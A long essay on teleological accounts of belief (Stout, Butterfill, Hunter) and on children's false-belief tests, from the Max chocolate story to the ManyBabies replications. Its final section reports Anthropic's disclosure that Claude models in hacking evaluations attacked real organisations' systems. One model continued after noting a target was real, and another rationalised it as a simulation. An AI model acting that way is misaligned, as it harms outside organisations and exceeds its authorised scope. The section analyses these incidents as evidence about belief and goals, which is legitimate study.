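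This deals with the difficulty that something that isn't the case can't explain anything. The fern's being alive doesn't explain why Martha watered it, but other facts do, such as the lack of rain. They explain it through a way of working out what to do that takes for granted that the fern is alive. Stout gives the example of a man who misremembers how to wire a plug and connects the blue wire to the live terminal. He moves his hand as he does because that is how to get the blue wire to that terminal, and he connects it there because the plug needs proper wiring. But that isn't how to wire a plug, so we can't say he connects it there because it is.

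The narrower process exists only because the full process has gone wrong or its inquiry into *p* is finished. If Martha scrapes the stem and finds it brown and dry inside, the process based on the assumption that the fern is alive ends, and one closer to the full process replaces it. Stout denied that the "smart" computer systems he considered had such processes, because they worked only from fixed assumptions, with nothing to adapt them to how things really were.

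Stout's definition also counts Price's man as believing that toadstools are poisonous, even though he eats one that he has mistaken for a mushroom. He doesn't do what would be rational if toadstools were poisonous, but Stout allows the narrower process to fail for reasons other than a failure to find out about *p* itself, such as not paying attention to something else. The man failed to find out what was on his plate. If someone had told him it was a toadstool, he would have put down his fork.

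A harder case is that of a man whose glass someone has glued to the table. He has never thought about glue, but he reaches for the glass without checking, which would be rational if the glass could move. The definition seems to imply that he falsely believes the glass isn't stuck, but we would ordinarily say that he had no view about it.

Stout does distinguish beliefs from things a person would have to find out first. He believes that grass is green, even when he isn't thinking about it, because he could act on this without looking. He doesn't believe that there is a single dandelion in the middle of the lawn if he would have to look outside to discover it. A chess player who needs a few minutes' thought to see that she should sacrifice her queen doesn't believe it when she starts thinking. But these examples don't settle what to say about the glue. If anyone asked the man, he could answer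 at once that the glass wasn't stuck, but perhaps only because the question had made him think about it.

### Intending, doubting and pretending

Intention has a parallel definition. Martha intends to keep the fern alive if and only if a process governing her behaviour takes it for granted that there is reason to keep it alive. Stout once walked to the bank on a Sunday to cash a cheque. The bank was shut, so the walk didn't serve that purpose, but cashing the cheque was still his purpose because he acted as would have been rational if the bank had been open.

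Stout tests the definition on an intention that seems to have no effect on what anyone does now. Suppose he intends to have a massive party on his eightieth birthday. If it became clear that he would forget, he would write himself a note today and make it difficult to back out later. If he wouldn't do anything like this, Stout says, he doesn't have the intention yet.

People also act on things they only half believe. On Stout's account, someone believes something with a given degree of confidence if the process governing her behaviour leads her to do what would be rational if that thing had the corresponding probability of being true. Martha may water the fern while thinking it is probably dead, just as Anna took her umbrella while thinking rain was unlikely. But if fetching the water became more trouble, Martha would stop sooner than someone who cared about the fern as much and was sure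 it was alive.

Ramsey measured confidence by preferences between gambles. Stout thinks this doesn't explain why those preferences measure confidence. He answers that someone who is equally happy to take either side of a bet is doing what would be rational if the probability matched the odds. He therefore needs probabilities that depend on the evidence and not on anyone's opinion, and he assumes that such probabilities exist.

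One of his examples tests this assumption. A box contains one die that lands six half the time and another that lands six a sixth of the time. Someone takes out one of them without his knowing which. His confidence that it will land six should be

½ × ½ + ½ × ⅙ = ⅓.

But he knows that the probability for this die is either ½ or ⅙, so he seems to have a degree of confidence of ⅓ without believing that the probability is ⅓. Stout answers that the probability is ⅓ relative to what he has found out, and either ½ or ⅙ relative to what he could find out. He believes both, and the two beliefs can affect what he does in different ways. If he has to bet now, he should use ⅓, but if he can look at the die first, he should plan a different bet for each result.

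Someone can also act as if the fern is alive without believing it. Suppose Martha has no idea whether it is alive, but waters it because her aunt gave it to her and is watching. Stout thinks that if she doesn't have the belief, she must have some such reason for acting as if she did, and that we can find a situation where the reason no longer applies. Once her aunt has gone, Martha won't water the fern without checking it first. If she had no such reason, and acted as if the fern were alive even when a great deal depended on being right, Stout sees no grounds for denying that she believed it.

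### How close this comes to behaviourism

Stout compares his account with those of Braithwaite and Ryle, and sometimes calls it behaviourist. He accepts that nobody can list all the conditions under which a person who expects rain will take an umbrella. Her eyes have to be open, for example, and her brain working. But he thinks we don't need the list if a real mechanism characteristically produces such behaviour, because we can refer to the mechanism without stating everything it needs to work.

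The circle of beliefs and desires is a more serious problem. Stout's solution is to identify a person's goals before her beliefs. We work out her goals from what she would do in situations where the facts are so plain that she will act on them if she is rational at all. We then work out her beliefs from what she would do in situations where she has to act without finding out more.

Samuel Johnson's penance shows how this might work. If Johnson goes out bareheaded whenever it is obviously raining and stays indoors whenever it is obviously dry, we can tell that his goal is to get soaked. If he then sets out bareheaded from a room with closed shutters, we can conclude that he believes it is raining. We didn't have to assume anything about this belief to discover his goal.

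But suppose Johnson wants a soaking only because he thinks that cold water cures gout. To discover that his goal is a cure, we need to know what he would do if it were also plain to him that cold water does nothing for gout. In the end, we may need a situation where every relevant fact is plain to him. Nobody is ever in that situation, and a man who learned so much might come to want different things. Stout's method therefore works only if we can say what Johnson would do while his goals stayed the same, and it is hard to see how we could know that without already knowing his goals.

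In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that proposition and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This allows for error as easily as Stout's definition does. But Martha's watering fits it equally well whether she wants the fern to live and thinks water will save it, or wants it to die and thinks water will kill it. Stalnaker recognised that such definitions fit too many combinations of belief and desire, and he added a requirement about how facts cause beliefs under good conditions. Stout would instead ask what Martha does when the effect of water on ferns is plain to her.

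Stout also argues that functionalists are "cheating". He imagines calling beliefs and desires "A-states" and "B-states" and attributing them by the rule that someone with an A-state about a means to an end, and a B-state about that end, tends to pursue the end by that means. We could describe Martha's behaviour this way, but he thinks the description wouldn't show that her behaviour makes sense. In his view, it seems to do so only because we already know what beliefs and desires are. Lewis could reply that he was defining mental states by their causes and effects, and that an account of what makes an action sensible can come from elsewhere. This reply seems fair, because Stout's argument shows only that causal roles aren't enough for a reason explanation, which leaves open whether they are enough for belief.

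Behaviourists have claimed Stout as one of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on behaviourism distinguishes methodological, psychological and analytical types. Stout asks the analytical behaviourist's question, which is what makes it correct to attribute a mental state. Methodological behaviourists, by contrast, say that psychologists should study behaviour and not mental states. But the psychologist Howard Rachlin thought that Stout's 1996 book also mattered to science. In *Philosophical Behaviorism* (1999), Rachlin reads it as arguing that we should understand beliefs and desires as interactions over time between overt behaviour and its overt consequences. He compares them with rats' lever presses and calls the view teleological behaviourism. He concludes that the psychologists best equipped to study the mind are those who analyse behaviour experimentally. In *About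 Teleological Behaviorism* (2013), he admitted that very few others publicly called themselves teleological behaviourists.

Rachlin is right that Stout doesn't treat beliefs as hidden events that produce behaviour. But a record of what Martha did and what happened next wouldn't include the fact that watering was worth doing, and Stout says we can't describe the process without the idea of rationality. He accepts that he has reduced talk of beliefs to talk of ways of behaving, but denies reducing it to physical terms.

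### Whether belief has come back in

The phrase "rational if the fern were alive" is about what there would be reason to do with a living fern in a drought, and doesn't mention what anyone believes. "Finding out" is more suspect, because finding out that the fern is alive sounds like coming to believe it on good grounds. Stout tries to define this too by the process that leads to action. He imagines staring out of the window at the rain. He is finding out that it is raining, even if he does nothing about it, because watching would help him to act if something depended on the rain. If he wanted to catch pneumonia, for example, he could now go and sleep outside.

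But he says that finding out supplies a fact that was not "apparent to the agent", and being apparent to someone is also close to a mental notion. He doesn't analyse what it is for information to be available either, and he allows that it may depend on what would seem obvious to a normal observer. The definition of Martha's belief might then mention how things seem to other people, though not Martha's own beliefs. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to define belief without relying on something very like it.

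Butterfill identifies another way the definition could be circular. Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. She likes lilies, and she also likes being given flowers of any kind, so two facts could justify buying them. Philosophers whom Butterfill calls Mentalists think that Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these is his reason. Those he calls Teleologists, including Stout, think that it depends on what has to be true for the action to achieve his purpose in the normal way. The two groups could agree about what everyone's reasons are, including Ashwin's, and still disagree about what makes them their reasons. If the Mentalists are right about all actions, we can't explain why Ashwin bought the lilies without relying on his state of mind, so we can't use that explanation to define his belief.

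Stout therefore needs some purposive actions not to depend on an awareness of reasons. Butterfill finds evidence of such actions in an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then gave it an aversion to the solution by making it ill, and kept it away from the solution while it recovered. When it could use the lever again, it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar. Once some solution arrived, the rat avoided it and then stopped pressing.

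If the rat had pressed the lever just because it associated pressing with something pleasant, its aversion should have discouraged it from the start. Butterfill concludes that the rat was pressing to get the solution and had not yet discovered that it no longer liked the solution. Rats probably don't think about their reasons as reasons, so this suggests that an action can have a purpose without such thoughts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Dickinson and Balleine accept that a more sophisticated theory of association might explain the result. But it fits Stout's account of intention well, since the rat acted as if the solution were worth getting until it found out otherwise.

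### Tom overtakes

Butterfill doesn't think that everything people do is like this. Tom is driving Ayesha and wants to impress her, so he overtakes recklessly, though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He isn't in a frenzy, so what he does has a purpose. He isn't misinformed either, so it is irrational and not just misguided. Butterfill argues that Teleologists can't explain this. On their view, Tom's reasons are only the facts that must hold for his action to succeed normally, and these always favour the action. To say what is irrational about overtaking, we need to mention that it won't impress Ayesha, which counts against it.

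Stout can account for some other kinds of irrationality more easily. A man may believe that he will be abroad for the second half of August, that he will keep an appointment at home on 20 August, and that he can't do both. He can act on any two of these beliefs together. But if someone asks where he will be on the 20th, he has to work out which belief is wrong. Working that out counts as finding out more, so the definition doesn't apply to this situation, and he can have all three beliefs until it arises.

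Someone can believe that 8² is 36, although this can't be true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it might seem that anything would be rational if 8² were 36. Stout suggests understanding "if 8² were 36" as we understand a game of make-believe. A pupil with this belief would replace 8² with 36 in an equation, and would answer 36 if her teacher asked. She wouldn't have to conclude that 6 equals 8, because that would involve more reasoning about whether 8² is 36. Stalnaker has more trouble with such errors, because he describes beliefs using possible worlds, and 8² isn't 36 in any of them. Hunter seems to face the same problem, since he says that when someone is wrong, things could have been as she believes.

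Tom's case is harder because he seems to need two beliefs that directly contradict each other. If he is overtaking in order to impress Ayesha, Stout has to say that he is acting as if it would impress her. But if offered a bet, Tom would bet that it wouldn't. Stout says that if someone in some situations does what would be rational if *p* were true, and in others does what would be rational if *p* were false, he believes neither *p* nor its opposite. Tom would then have no belief about whether overtaking will impress Ayesha, and we could no longer say that he was acting against what he knew.

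Stout has another explanation for the case of a man who refuses to accept clear evidence that he has an Oedipus complex. The man avoids believing it by arranging his goals so that nothing he does has to depend on whether he has one. This describes some self-deception well, but Tom isn't deceiving himself. Butterfill's objection therefore seems right, unless we deny that Tom can be overtaking *in order to* impress Ayesha while knowing that it won't work.

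Butterfill concludes that there are two kinds of purposive action. Some actions, such as the rat's pressing or a person's running for a bus, happen because they are in fact reasonable. Others happen partly because the agent is aware of reasons for doing them. Stout's definition could still give us a notion of belief that suits the first kind, but we would need another for the second. The single case of Tom, the irrational driver, isn't much evidence for such a large division, since it may show only that people can think about their reasons as well as respond to them. But it does cast doubt on whether the definition covers every belief.

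### Whether beliefs make anything happen

Stout takes the explanation of Martha's watering to be both teleological and causal. Sehon (2000), in *An argument against the causal theory of action explanation*, agrees that explanations of action are teleological but denies that they are causal. He argues that beliefs could causally explain behaviour only if they were brain states, and that they are not.

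Walden's review of Sehon's 2005 book *Teleological Realism* illustrates the more common view with Telemachus, who travelled to Sparta because he wanted to find his father Odysseus and believed he could do so by talking to Menelaus. On this view, the explanation is causal, like an explanation of why a dam burst. Sehon holds that it gives only the purpose of his journey.

Stout doesn't identify beliefs with brain states either, but he thinks they can still belong in a causal explanation. Like the referee's belief, Martha's is a fact about how the process of acting works, not an input to it. When Stout checked one morning and found no mail, he simultaneously came to believe that there was no mail and that Smith's letter hadn't come. The belief about the mail makes sense of the belief about the letter, but didn't arise first and cause it.

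The facts the process responds to also have a causal role. Stout compares them with the distance between two bodies. Gravity, not the distance, pulls the bodies together, but we have to mention the distance to explain how strong the pull is. Similarly, the drought didn't carry Martha's can to the fern, but it is part of the explanation of why she did. Stout also thinks that someone who asks why Martha watered the fern may want to know what made it happen, and that a teleological explanation answers this question. Sehon has to say what the person learns instead, and he has to answer Davidson's question about what makes one of two good reasons the one Martha acted on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, the causal view remains dominant.

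Hunter also denies that beliefs play a causal role. He thinks that believing something gives a person reasons to use the abilities she already has, without changing what she is able or disposed to do. Martha could water ferns before she came home, and believing that this one is alive gives her a reason to water it. On his definition, she is then in a position to do, think and feel things in the light of that possibility. He compares believing with owning. Ingrid may own twenty books, but it makes little sense to ask how many "possessings" she has, and he thinks it makes no more sense to count a person's states of believing.

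Stout can explain Martha's position by the process that governs her actions, while Hunter doesn't try to define it in other terms. But Hunter's definition has an advantage when beliefs can't lead to action. Stout's definition does cover ordinary beliefs without practical use, such as Price's belief that a land bridge once joined Britain to the Continent, because Price would tell us so if we asked him and he had reason to speak the truth. Galen Strawson's weather watchers, however, can't do anything. On Hunter's definition, they may still believe that it will rain, because they can think about the rain and dread it. On Stout's, they have no beliefs, since no process leads them to act. Stout holds that it makes no sense to attribute a mental state to someone if it couldn't show itself somehow, and says that he can find no correct attribution of belief that casts doubt on this. If we can really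 imagine the weather watchers, they seem to be a counterexample.

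## Max and the moved chocolate: how children learn to explain mistaken action

Stout defines a false belief by what would be rational if it were true. The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler think that ordinary people make sense of one another's mistakes in a similar way, and that children can't do this until they are about four. Most of the evidence comes from variations on a story about a boy called Max, whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out.

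### Why the test needs a mistake

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a person facing a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and she usually picked out a photograph of the solution. She could have done this by understanding what the person wanted, or just by knowing that standing on a box is the way to reach high bananas, without thinking about anybody's mind.

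Dennett, commenting on the paper in the same issue, suggested that a mistake would be more revealing. He described children at a Punch and Judy show who squeal with delight as Punch prepares to throw a box over a cliff. They know that Judy climbed out while he wasn't looking, and that he thinks she is still inside. Knowing only that the box was empty would give them no reason to squeal.

As with the woman's keys, we can predict what people will do from the facts as long as they aren't mistaken. If nobody has moved Max's chocolate, a child who knows where it is and that Max wants it can predict where he will look without considering what he thinks. If someone has moved it, the child will be right only if she considers Max's false belief or has some other way of predicting what mistaken people do.

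Heinz Wimmer and Perner turned this idea into a test in 1983. Pierre Jacob, a philosopher who has criticised Perner's later work, retells the story in Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* Max and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Max leaves. His mother uses some of it in a cake, puts the rest in a green cupboard and leaves too. He comes back for his chocolate, and the experimenter asks the child where Max will look.

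Wimmer and Perner gave two stories of this kind to children aged three to nine. None of the three-year-olds chose the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. In later versions, most children pass by the age of about four and a half. Younger children usually say that Max will go to the green cupboard, where the chocolate really is, so they aren't just guessing.

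They usually haven't forgotten the story either. In *Mental files theory of mind*, Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017) gave two similar stories to 129 children aged roughly three to seven. The children were right 96% of the time when asked where the object had been at first and where it was now. But in both stories, 27 of them were wrong about what Max would say if someone asked him where it was. These 27 children were four and a quarter on average, about a year and a half younger than the others.

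### What Max has reason to do

Perner and Roessler published their explanation of these results in 2010 and 2012. *The practical other* (Perner, Priewasser and Roessler, 2018) restates it with the example of someone who goes to a cafeteria to eat. She has a reason to go there because it would be good for her to eat something and the cafeteria has food. Anyone might know these facts, and they could also give a friend a reason to fetch her some food.

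On this account, young children understand actions only by finding facts of this kind, which make the action worth doing. Perner and Roessler call this "pure teleology". Children can still consider some facts about minds. A three-year-old can understand that hunger is unpleasant and that this makes eating worthwhile. She can also recognize that someone with a bad knee won't be able to walk to the cafeteria. But she doesn't ask how things look to the person acting. She thinks Max should go to the green cupboard, because it would be good for him to have his chocolate and the chocolate is there. Since she expects people to do what they should, she expects him to go there.

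An older child can still think about reasons when Max is wrong, but it takes her more steps:

1. She keeps track of which events Max was in a position to notice. He was there when the chocolate went into the blue cupboard, but not when his mother moved it.
2. She supposes that only those events happened. The chocolate would then still be in the blue cupboard.
3. She works out what there would be reason to do in that case, which is to look in the blue cupboard.
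4. She expects Max to do it.

In this way she can make sense of what Max does without thinking he has a good reason to do it. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler contrast this with the view that being rational is just making one's actions fit one's beliefs and desires. On that view, it seems Max in some sense *ought* to look in the blue cupboard. But advising him to look there would be very misleading if we knew the cupboard was empty.

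Psychologists have more often explained the test in two other ways. According to "theory theory", children learn general laws about mental states, for example that people who want something do whatever they think will get it. According to "simulation theory", a child imagines being in Max's position, notices what she would decide to do, and expects Max to do the same. Neither theory starts from the facts that would make Max's search worthwhile.

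Jacob objects that Perner and Roessler give an account of how children explain actions, while the test asks children to *predict* what Max will do, before he has done anything that needs explaining. This objection seems too strict. If people generally do what there is reason to do, a child can use reasons to predict actions as well as to explain them, much as someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance does. Jacob accepts that a young teleologist could reason this way, but he thinks psychologists need to test whether predicting and explaining are the same task for young children.

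Perner and Roessler's account resembles Hornsby's claim that we understand explanations by belief only because we understand explanations by facts. It also resembles Stout's definition, but Stout was trying to define belief, whereas Perner and Roessler describe how people come to understand it. The difference matters because a three-year-old who fails the test can still have false beliefs, and what those beliefs consist in doesn't depend on whether she could explain Max's false belief.

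So Lewis could be right that a belief is an inner state with a certain causal role, even if children learn to recognise beliefs by thinking about reasons. But the way children learn about belief could still count against some claims about the concept of belief. Hornsby's claim would look much less plausible if infants understood false beliefs before they could explain anything by facts. And if the platitudes Lewis relies on were mainly about reasons rather than causes, he would have left out something that people mean by "belief".

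### If the girl had come instead

In the second of the four steps, the child has to work out how things would be if something had happened differently. So if Perner and Roessler's account is right, children who have trouble with "what if" questions should also have trouble with false beliefs, and they should make the same mistakes about both. Theory theory doesn't predict this. If a child knows the rule that people think things are where they last saw them, she can apply it to Max without imagining that anything had happened differently.

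In 1998 Kevin Riggs and colleagues asked three- and four-year-olds where Max would look, and also where the chocolate would be if his mother hadn't baked a cake. Children who got one right tended to get the other right, and differences in age and language skills didn't account for this. But in these stories the only likely wrong answer to either question is the place where the chocolate really is. A child who can't stop thinking about that place will get both questions wrong, even if she works out the two answers in completely different ways.

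To separate these possibilities, later experimenters needed stories in which children could make another kind of mistake. Suppose Carol and Ben both walk across a clean floor in muddy shoes. If Carol had taken hers off, the floor would still be dirty because of Ben. Rafetseder and Perner, in *Belief and Counterfactuality*, report that over 80% of five- and six-year-olds in an earlier study said that the floor would be clean. These children could suppose that Carol had taken her shoes off but didn't keep the rest of the story the same.

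Rafetseder and Perner then looked for this mistake in children's answers about belief. In their story, Ben leaves blue footprints on a floor and goes out, then Sarah comes in and adds red ones. The experimenter asks what Ben thinks the floor looks like, and what it would look like if Sarah hadn't walked on it with dirty shoes. The children, aged three to seven, answered by pointing to one of four pictures. The right picture for both questions shows only blue footprints, but a child who forgets to include Ben's footprints will choose a clean floor. Answers to the two questions were strongly related, with a partial correlation of .51 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Few children chose the picture of the floor as it really was.

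Rafetseder, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs*, used a harder story. A mother keeps sweets for her tall son and her small daughter. Whichever child finds them takes them to his or her own room, but the girl can't reach the high shelf. One day the mother puts the sweets on the high shelf. The boy takes them, ducking as he comes and goes, so that his mother, who only catches a glimpse, thinks that it was the girl. The experimenter asks two questions:

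- Where does the mother think the sweets are now?
- If the girl had come instead of the boy, where would the sweets be now?

The answer to both questions is "on the high shelf", because the girl couldn't have reached the sweets. A child who remembers only that the girl takes sweets to her room will answer "in the girl's room" both times.

In an easier story, the sweets are on the bottom of the cupboard and the girl takes them while wearing her brother's sweater. The mother thinks it was the boy. He can reach both places, so "in the boy's room" is correct whether or not the participant remembers where the sweets were. Each participant heard two hard stories and two easy ones. The second story of each kind was about a squirrel and a dwarf who collect nuts. The average numbers of correct answers, out of two, were as follows.

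| Age | Hard stories, belief | Hard stories, "what if" | Easy stories, belief | Easy stories, "what if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| 9–11 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| 12–14 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 1.75 |
| Adults | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.95 | 1.90 |

The seven- and eight-year-olds were right about the mother's belief only a fifth of the time in the hard stories, although children usually pass Wimmer and Perner's test at four or five. They had all correctly said who the mother thought had been in the kitchen. Their errors were about where the sweets would be if she were right.

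The two kinds of answer correlated at .56 across the 80 participants, 20 of whom were adults, and at .47 after controlling for age. Most mistakes were of the predicted kind, such as "in the girl's room", and 39 participants gave the same type of answer to all four questions about the hard stories.

The second experiment was simpler and included younger children. The mother puts sweets on a shelf, where her son usually finds them and takes them to his room. This time they fall off and the dog carries them into the garden. The boy finds nothing, but his mother sees him leave the kitchen and go to his room. She should think the sweets are in his room, which is also where they would be if they hadn't fallen. Children who get this wrong typically say that she thinks the sweets are on the shelf, or that they would be there. For 85 children aged three to twelve, the correlation was .73, or .56 after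 allowing for age, and 44 of them gave the same type of answer to all four questions.

The higher correlation may be partly due to the wording, which made the two questions more alike than they were in the first experiment. The experimenter introduced the belief question by saying that the mother didn't see the sweets fall, and then asked where they would be if they *hadn't* fallen. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, and it also shows that changing the story to make the "what if" question harder makes the belief question harder too.

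Rafetseder and colleagues consider several other explanations. Children might have forgotten where the mother first put the sweets, but in the first experiment only one child got this wrong when asked. Children might also not realise that other people draw conclusions from what they believe, as some earlier work on middle childhood suggests. In the hard story about the sweets, however, the mother doesn't have to draw a new conclusion, because she already thinks the sweets are on the high shelf and only has to go on thinking so.

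They also argue, less convincingly, against simulation theory. The mother really thinks that the girl came in, so they say a child who imagined being the mother should reach the right answer without any "what if" reasoning. But the child knows that it was the boy, so to imagine being the mother she has to suppose something she knows to be false. She may then forget about the high shelf, just as she does when the experimenter asks her directly what would have happened.

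The experiments are good evidence that children work out what people believe partly by supposing that things are different from how they are. They are weaker evidence that children do this by thinking about *reasons*, because both questions are about where the sweets are or would be, not what anyone should do.

Perner, Priewasser and Roessler describe a study of a competitive game that comes closer to testing this. Three children took turns to throw dice and collect beads, and the first to fill a stack won. They could take beads from a common supply or from another player. On Perner and Roessler's account, a young child thinks that a goal has to be really worth achieving. It can't be good both that Anna fills her stack and that Ben stops her, so the child should see little point in taking Anna's beads. The child should begin to see the point on understanding that the two players can view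 the same outcome differently.

Children who passed the false-belief test took beads from other players two and a half times as often as those who failed. This result fits poorly with the common view that children understand differences in desire well before differences in belief. But children who pass the test are usually older, and older children may also be better at planning or less worried about upsetting a friend. So their taking beads more often doesn't show that they had a new understanding of what makes a goal worth pursuing.

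### Infants who look and help

Perner himself found the first sign that younger children might understand more than their answers show. In a 1994 study with Wendy Clements, most three-year-olds said the person in the story would go to where the object really was. But while they waited for him to appear, they looked towards the place where he had left it.

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published a study of 15-month-old infants that measured how long they looked at events, as Wynn had done with hidden toys. The infants watched a woman and two boxes, one of which held a toy she wanted. They looked longer when she reached for a box other than the one she believed held the toy, whether her belief was true or false. This suggests that they expected her to act on her belief, almost three years before children usually pass the test with Max.

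Perner and Ted Ruffman replied that the infants may have learned only that people look for things where they last saw them. Someone who knows this rule can predict what a mistaken person will do without realizing that the person is mistaken. A critic could say the same about four-year-olds who pass the original test. But the rule wouldn't help anyone with the story about the sweets, in which the mother is wrong about who came in.

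Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, responded to doubts about looking times by studying how infants help someone. A man puts a toy in one of two boxes, and an experimenter moves it to the other. The man then tries to open the first box, which is now empty, and can't. If he was out of the room when the toy was moved, 18-month-olds tended to open the other box and get the toy for him. If he saw it moved, they tended to help him open the empty box. He tries to open the empty box in both cases, so the infants seem to have used what he believed to work out what he wanted.

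Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2018), in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, offered a different explanation. When the experimenter moves the toy secretly, it looks like a game of hide-and-seek, which makes it clear that the toy belongs to the man and that he will want it back. When he comes in, children already expect him to want the toy, and they know where it is, so they get it for him. If he watches the toy being moved, nothing suggests that he wants it, and children help him with the box he is trying to open.

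Priewasser and colleagues first repeated the original experiment with 28 children aged 18 to 32 months, and again found more help with finding the toy when the adult had a false belief. But they say in a note on the data that the result doesn't clearly rule out there being no difference. They then tested 54 children using three boxes. The adult put her toy in box A, the experimenter moved it to box B, and the adult came back and tried to open box C. She had no reason to think the toy was ever in C, so if children worked out what she wanted from what she believed, they should have concluded that she wanted to open C for some other reason, and helped her open it. But when she had been away while the toy was moved, most of them opened B and got her the toy.

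Jacob criticises this explanation in *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, published by Cognition and Culture. He argues that children can't see that someone has gone to the wrong box unless they understand that she has a false belief. If they think only about facts that are good reasons, they should be mystified when she tries to open an empty box, because there is no reason to open it. He also thinks the three-box experiment proves little. Children may be baffled when she goes to C, but they can still see that she is wrong about where her toy is and may decide that giving it to her is most helpful.

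Perner, Rafetseder and Priewasser replied in the comments that going to the empty box is a mistake because the toy isn't there, not because of anything the searcher thinks. This is a good answer to Jacob's first point. We can see that a man pushing a door marked "pull" is going about it the wrong way before we have any idea why. A child who knows what someone is after can notice that the person is failing and put it right, and needs to think about belief only to explain the failure.

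Jacob's point about the third box also seems right, because people who understand beliefs don't always use them to work out what someone wants. But if children would get the toy for her just because they know she wants it, they might have done so in the original experiment for the same reason. The new results make the original ones much weaker evidence that 18-month-olds understand false belief, though they don't show that 18-month-olds don't understand it.

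### Five hundred toddlers

The evidence from infants also became less secure when other laboratories tried to reproduce it. *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults*, by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, cites a 2018 review by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished attempts, in which failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes. One later failed attempt to reproduce an influential 2007 experiment involved two laboratories and some of the original researchers. The experiment used anticipatory looking, a method in which a film shows someone about to fetch an object and a camera records where the viewer looks first. In several studies using this method, many children didn't look ahead at all, even when no one in the film was mistaken.

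Schuwerk and colleagues belong to ManyBabies 2, a project that brings together researchers who had found early understanding of belief and others who had failed to find it. Baillargeon and Perner are both members. The members agreed on the films and the analysis before collecting any data. They decided to start with a simpler question than false belief, which was whether people look ahead differently depending on whether a character has seen where something went. A film that can't reveal even this difference is of little use for studying false beliefs.

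Schuwerk and colleagues (2025) tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults looked ahead differently depending on whether the character knew where the object was, but the toddlers did not show the expected difference. Toddlers in the pilot studies had looked ahead to where a character was going, so the films could hold their attention. According to Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), a journal had accepted the study's design but was still reviewing the results in June 2025.

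This result mainly makes anticipatory looking less trustworthy at this age, and that method produced the largest share of the evidence for early understanding of false beliefs. Opponents of Perner and Roessler therefore can't rely much on this evidence, but the method's failure gives Perner and Roessler no positive support either. The study didn't test whether toddlers can understand false beliefs, so it doesn't show that they can't. Nor does it show that they can't tell knowledge from ignorance, which many other experiments suggest they can.

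Other methods may do better. Zimmer also reports an experiment on the words "know" and "think" with 199 toddlers aged 27 months and 131 aged 36 months. Their eye movements showed that even the younger group could tell the words apart and preferred the speaker who said "know". Perner and Roessler could accept this, since a child can learn that some speakers are better guides to where things are without understanding that the others may have false beliefs.

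*Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs* reports a result that Perner and Roessler would find harder to accept. In the study, 18-month-olds could point to show a partner which of two containers held an object. They pointed more often when the partner had out-of-date information than when she had none. A partner with no information would guess correctly half the time, while a misinformed one would always choose the wrong container. The infants therefore seemed to distinguish between having a false belief and having no belief. The comparison was exploratory, so other laboratories need to repeat it. If they find the same result, Perner and Roessler will have to explain how an infant can tell that someone will go to the wrong place without first working out where that person thinks the object is.

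## AI agents in misconfigured tests: a false belief or a different goal

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. It had found six such cases in a review of 141,006 test runs. In each case, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model had to find a piece of secret information, called a flag, on another machine in a fictional network. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests had misunderstood each other.

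Anthropic says the models acted under "the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope", meaning they thought everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, which suggests they were trying to get out, but Anthropic says none of them deliberately tried to escape.

Someone who sees Max go to the wrong cupboard already knows that he wants his chocolate. With these models, we have to work out both what they believed and what they wanted. Two explanations fit the attacks. Perhaps the models would have left the three organisations alone if they had realised that the systems were not part of the test. Or perhaps they wanted the flag and did not care whose systems they attacked.

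### When the evidence came in

The two explanations predict different behaviour when a model discovers its mistake. All three models in these incidents came across evidence that their targets were real, and they responded differently.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked the same organisation in four runs. In all four it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. That is also a false belief, but a different one, since a real company could have agreed to take part. Anthropic later says that whenever a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. Anthropic's own description of the incident supports this for only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model may have been indifferent.

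Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that if it were on the real internet, the step it was planning would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited, and it thought the systems' 2026 date proved that someone had staged them. Both the organisations and the date were genuine. It never reconsidered, and it assumed that later activity by outside systems was scripted.

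The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, treated real systems as simulated for most of its run. Then it found that one belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

This is the best evidence for a false belief, because the discovery should have made no difference to a model that would attack systems regardless of who owned them. The model might also have stopped because a system unconnected to the exercise was unlikely to contain the flag. But a model whose only goal was to find the flag would have moved on to another target, and Anthropic says this one gave up the task.

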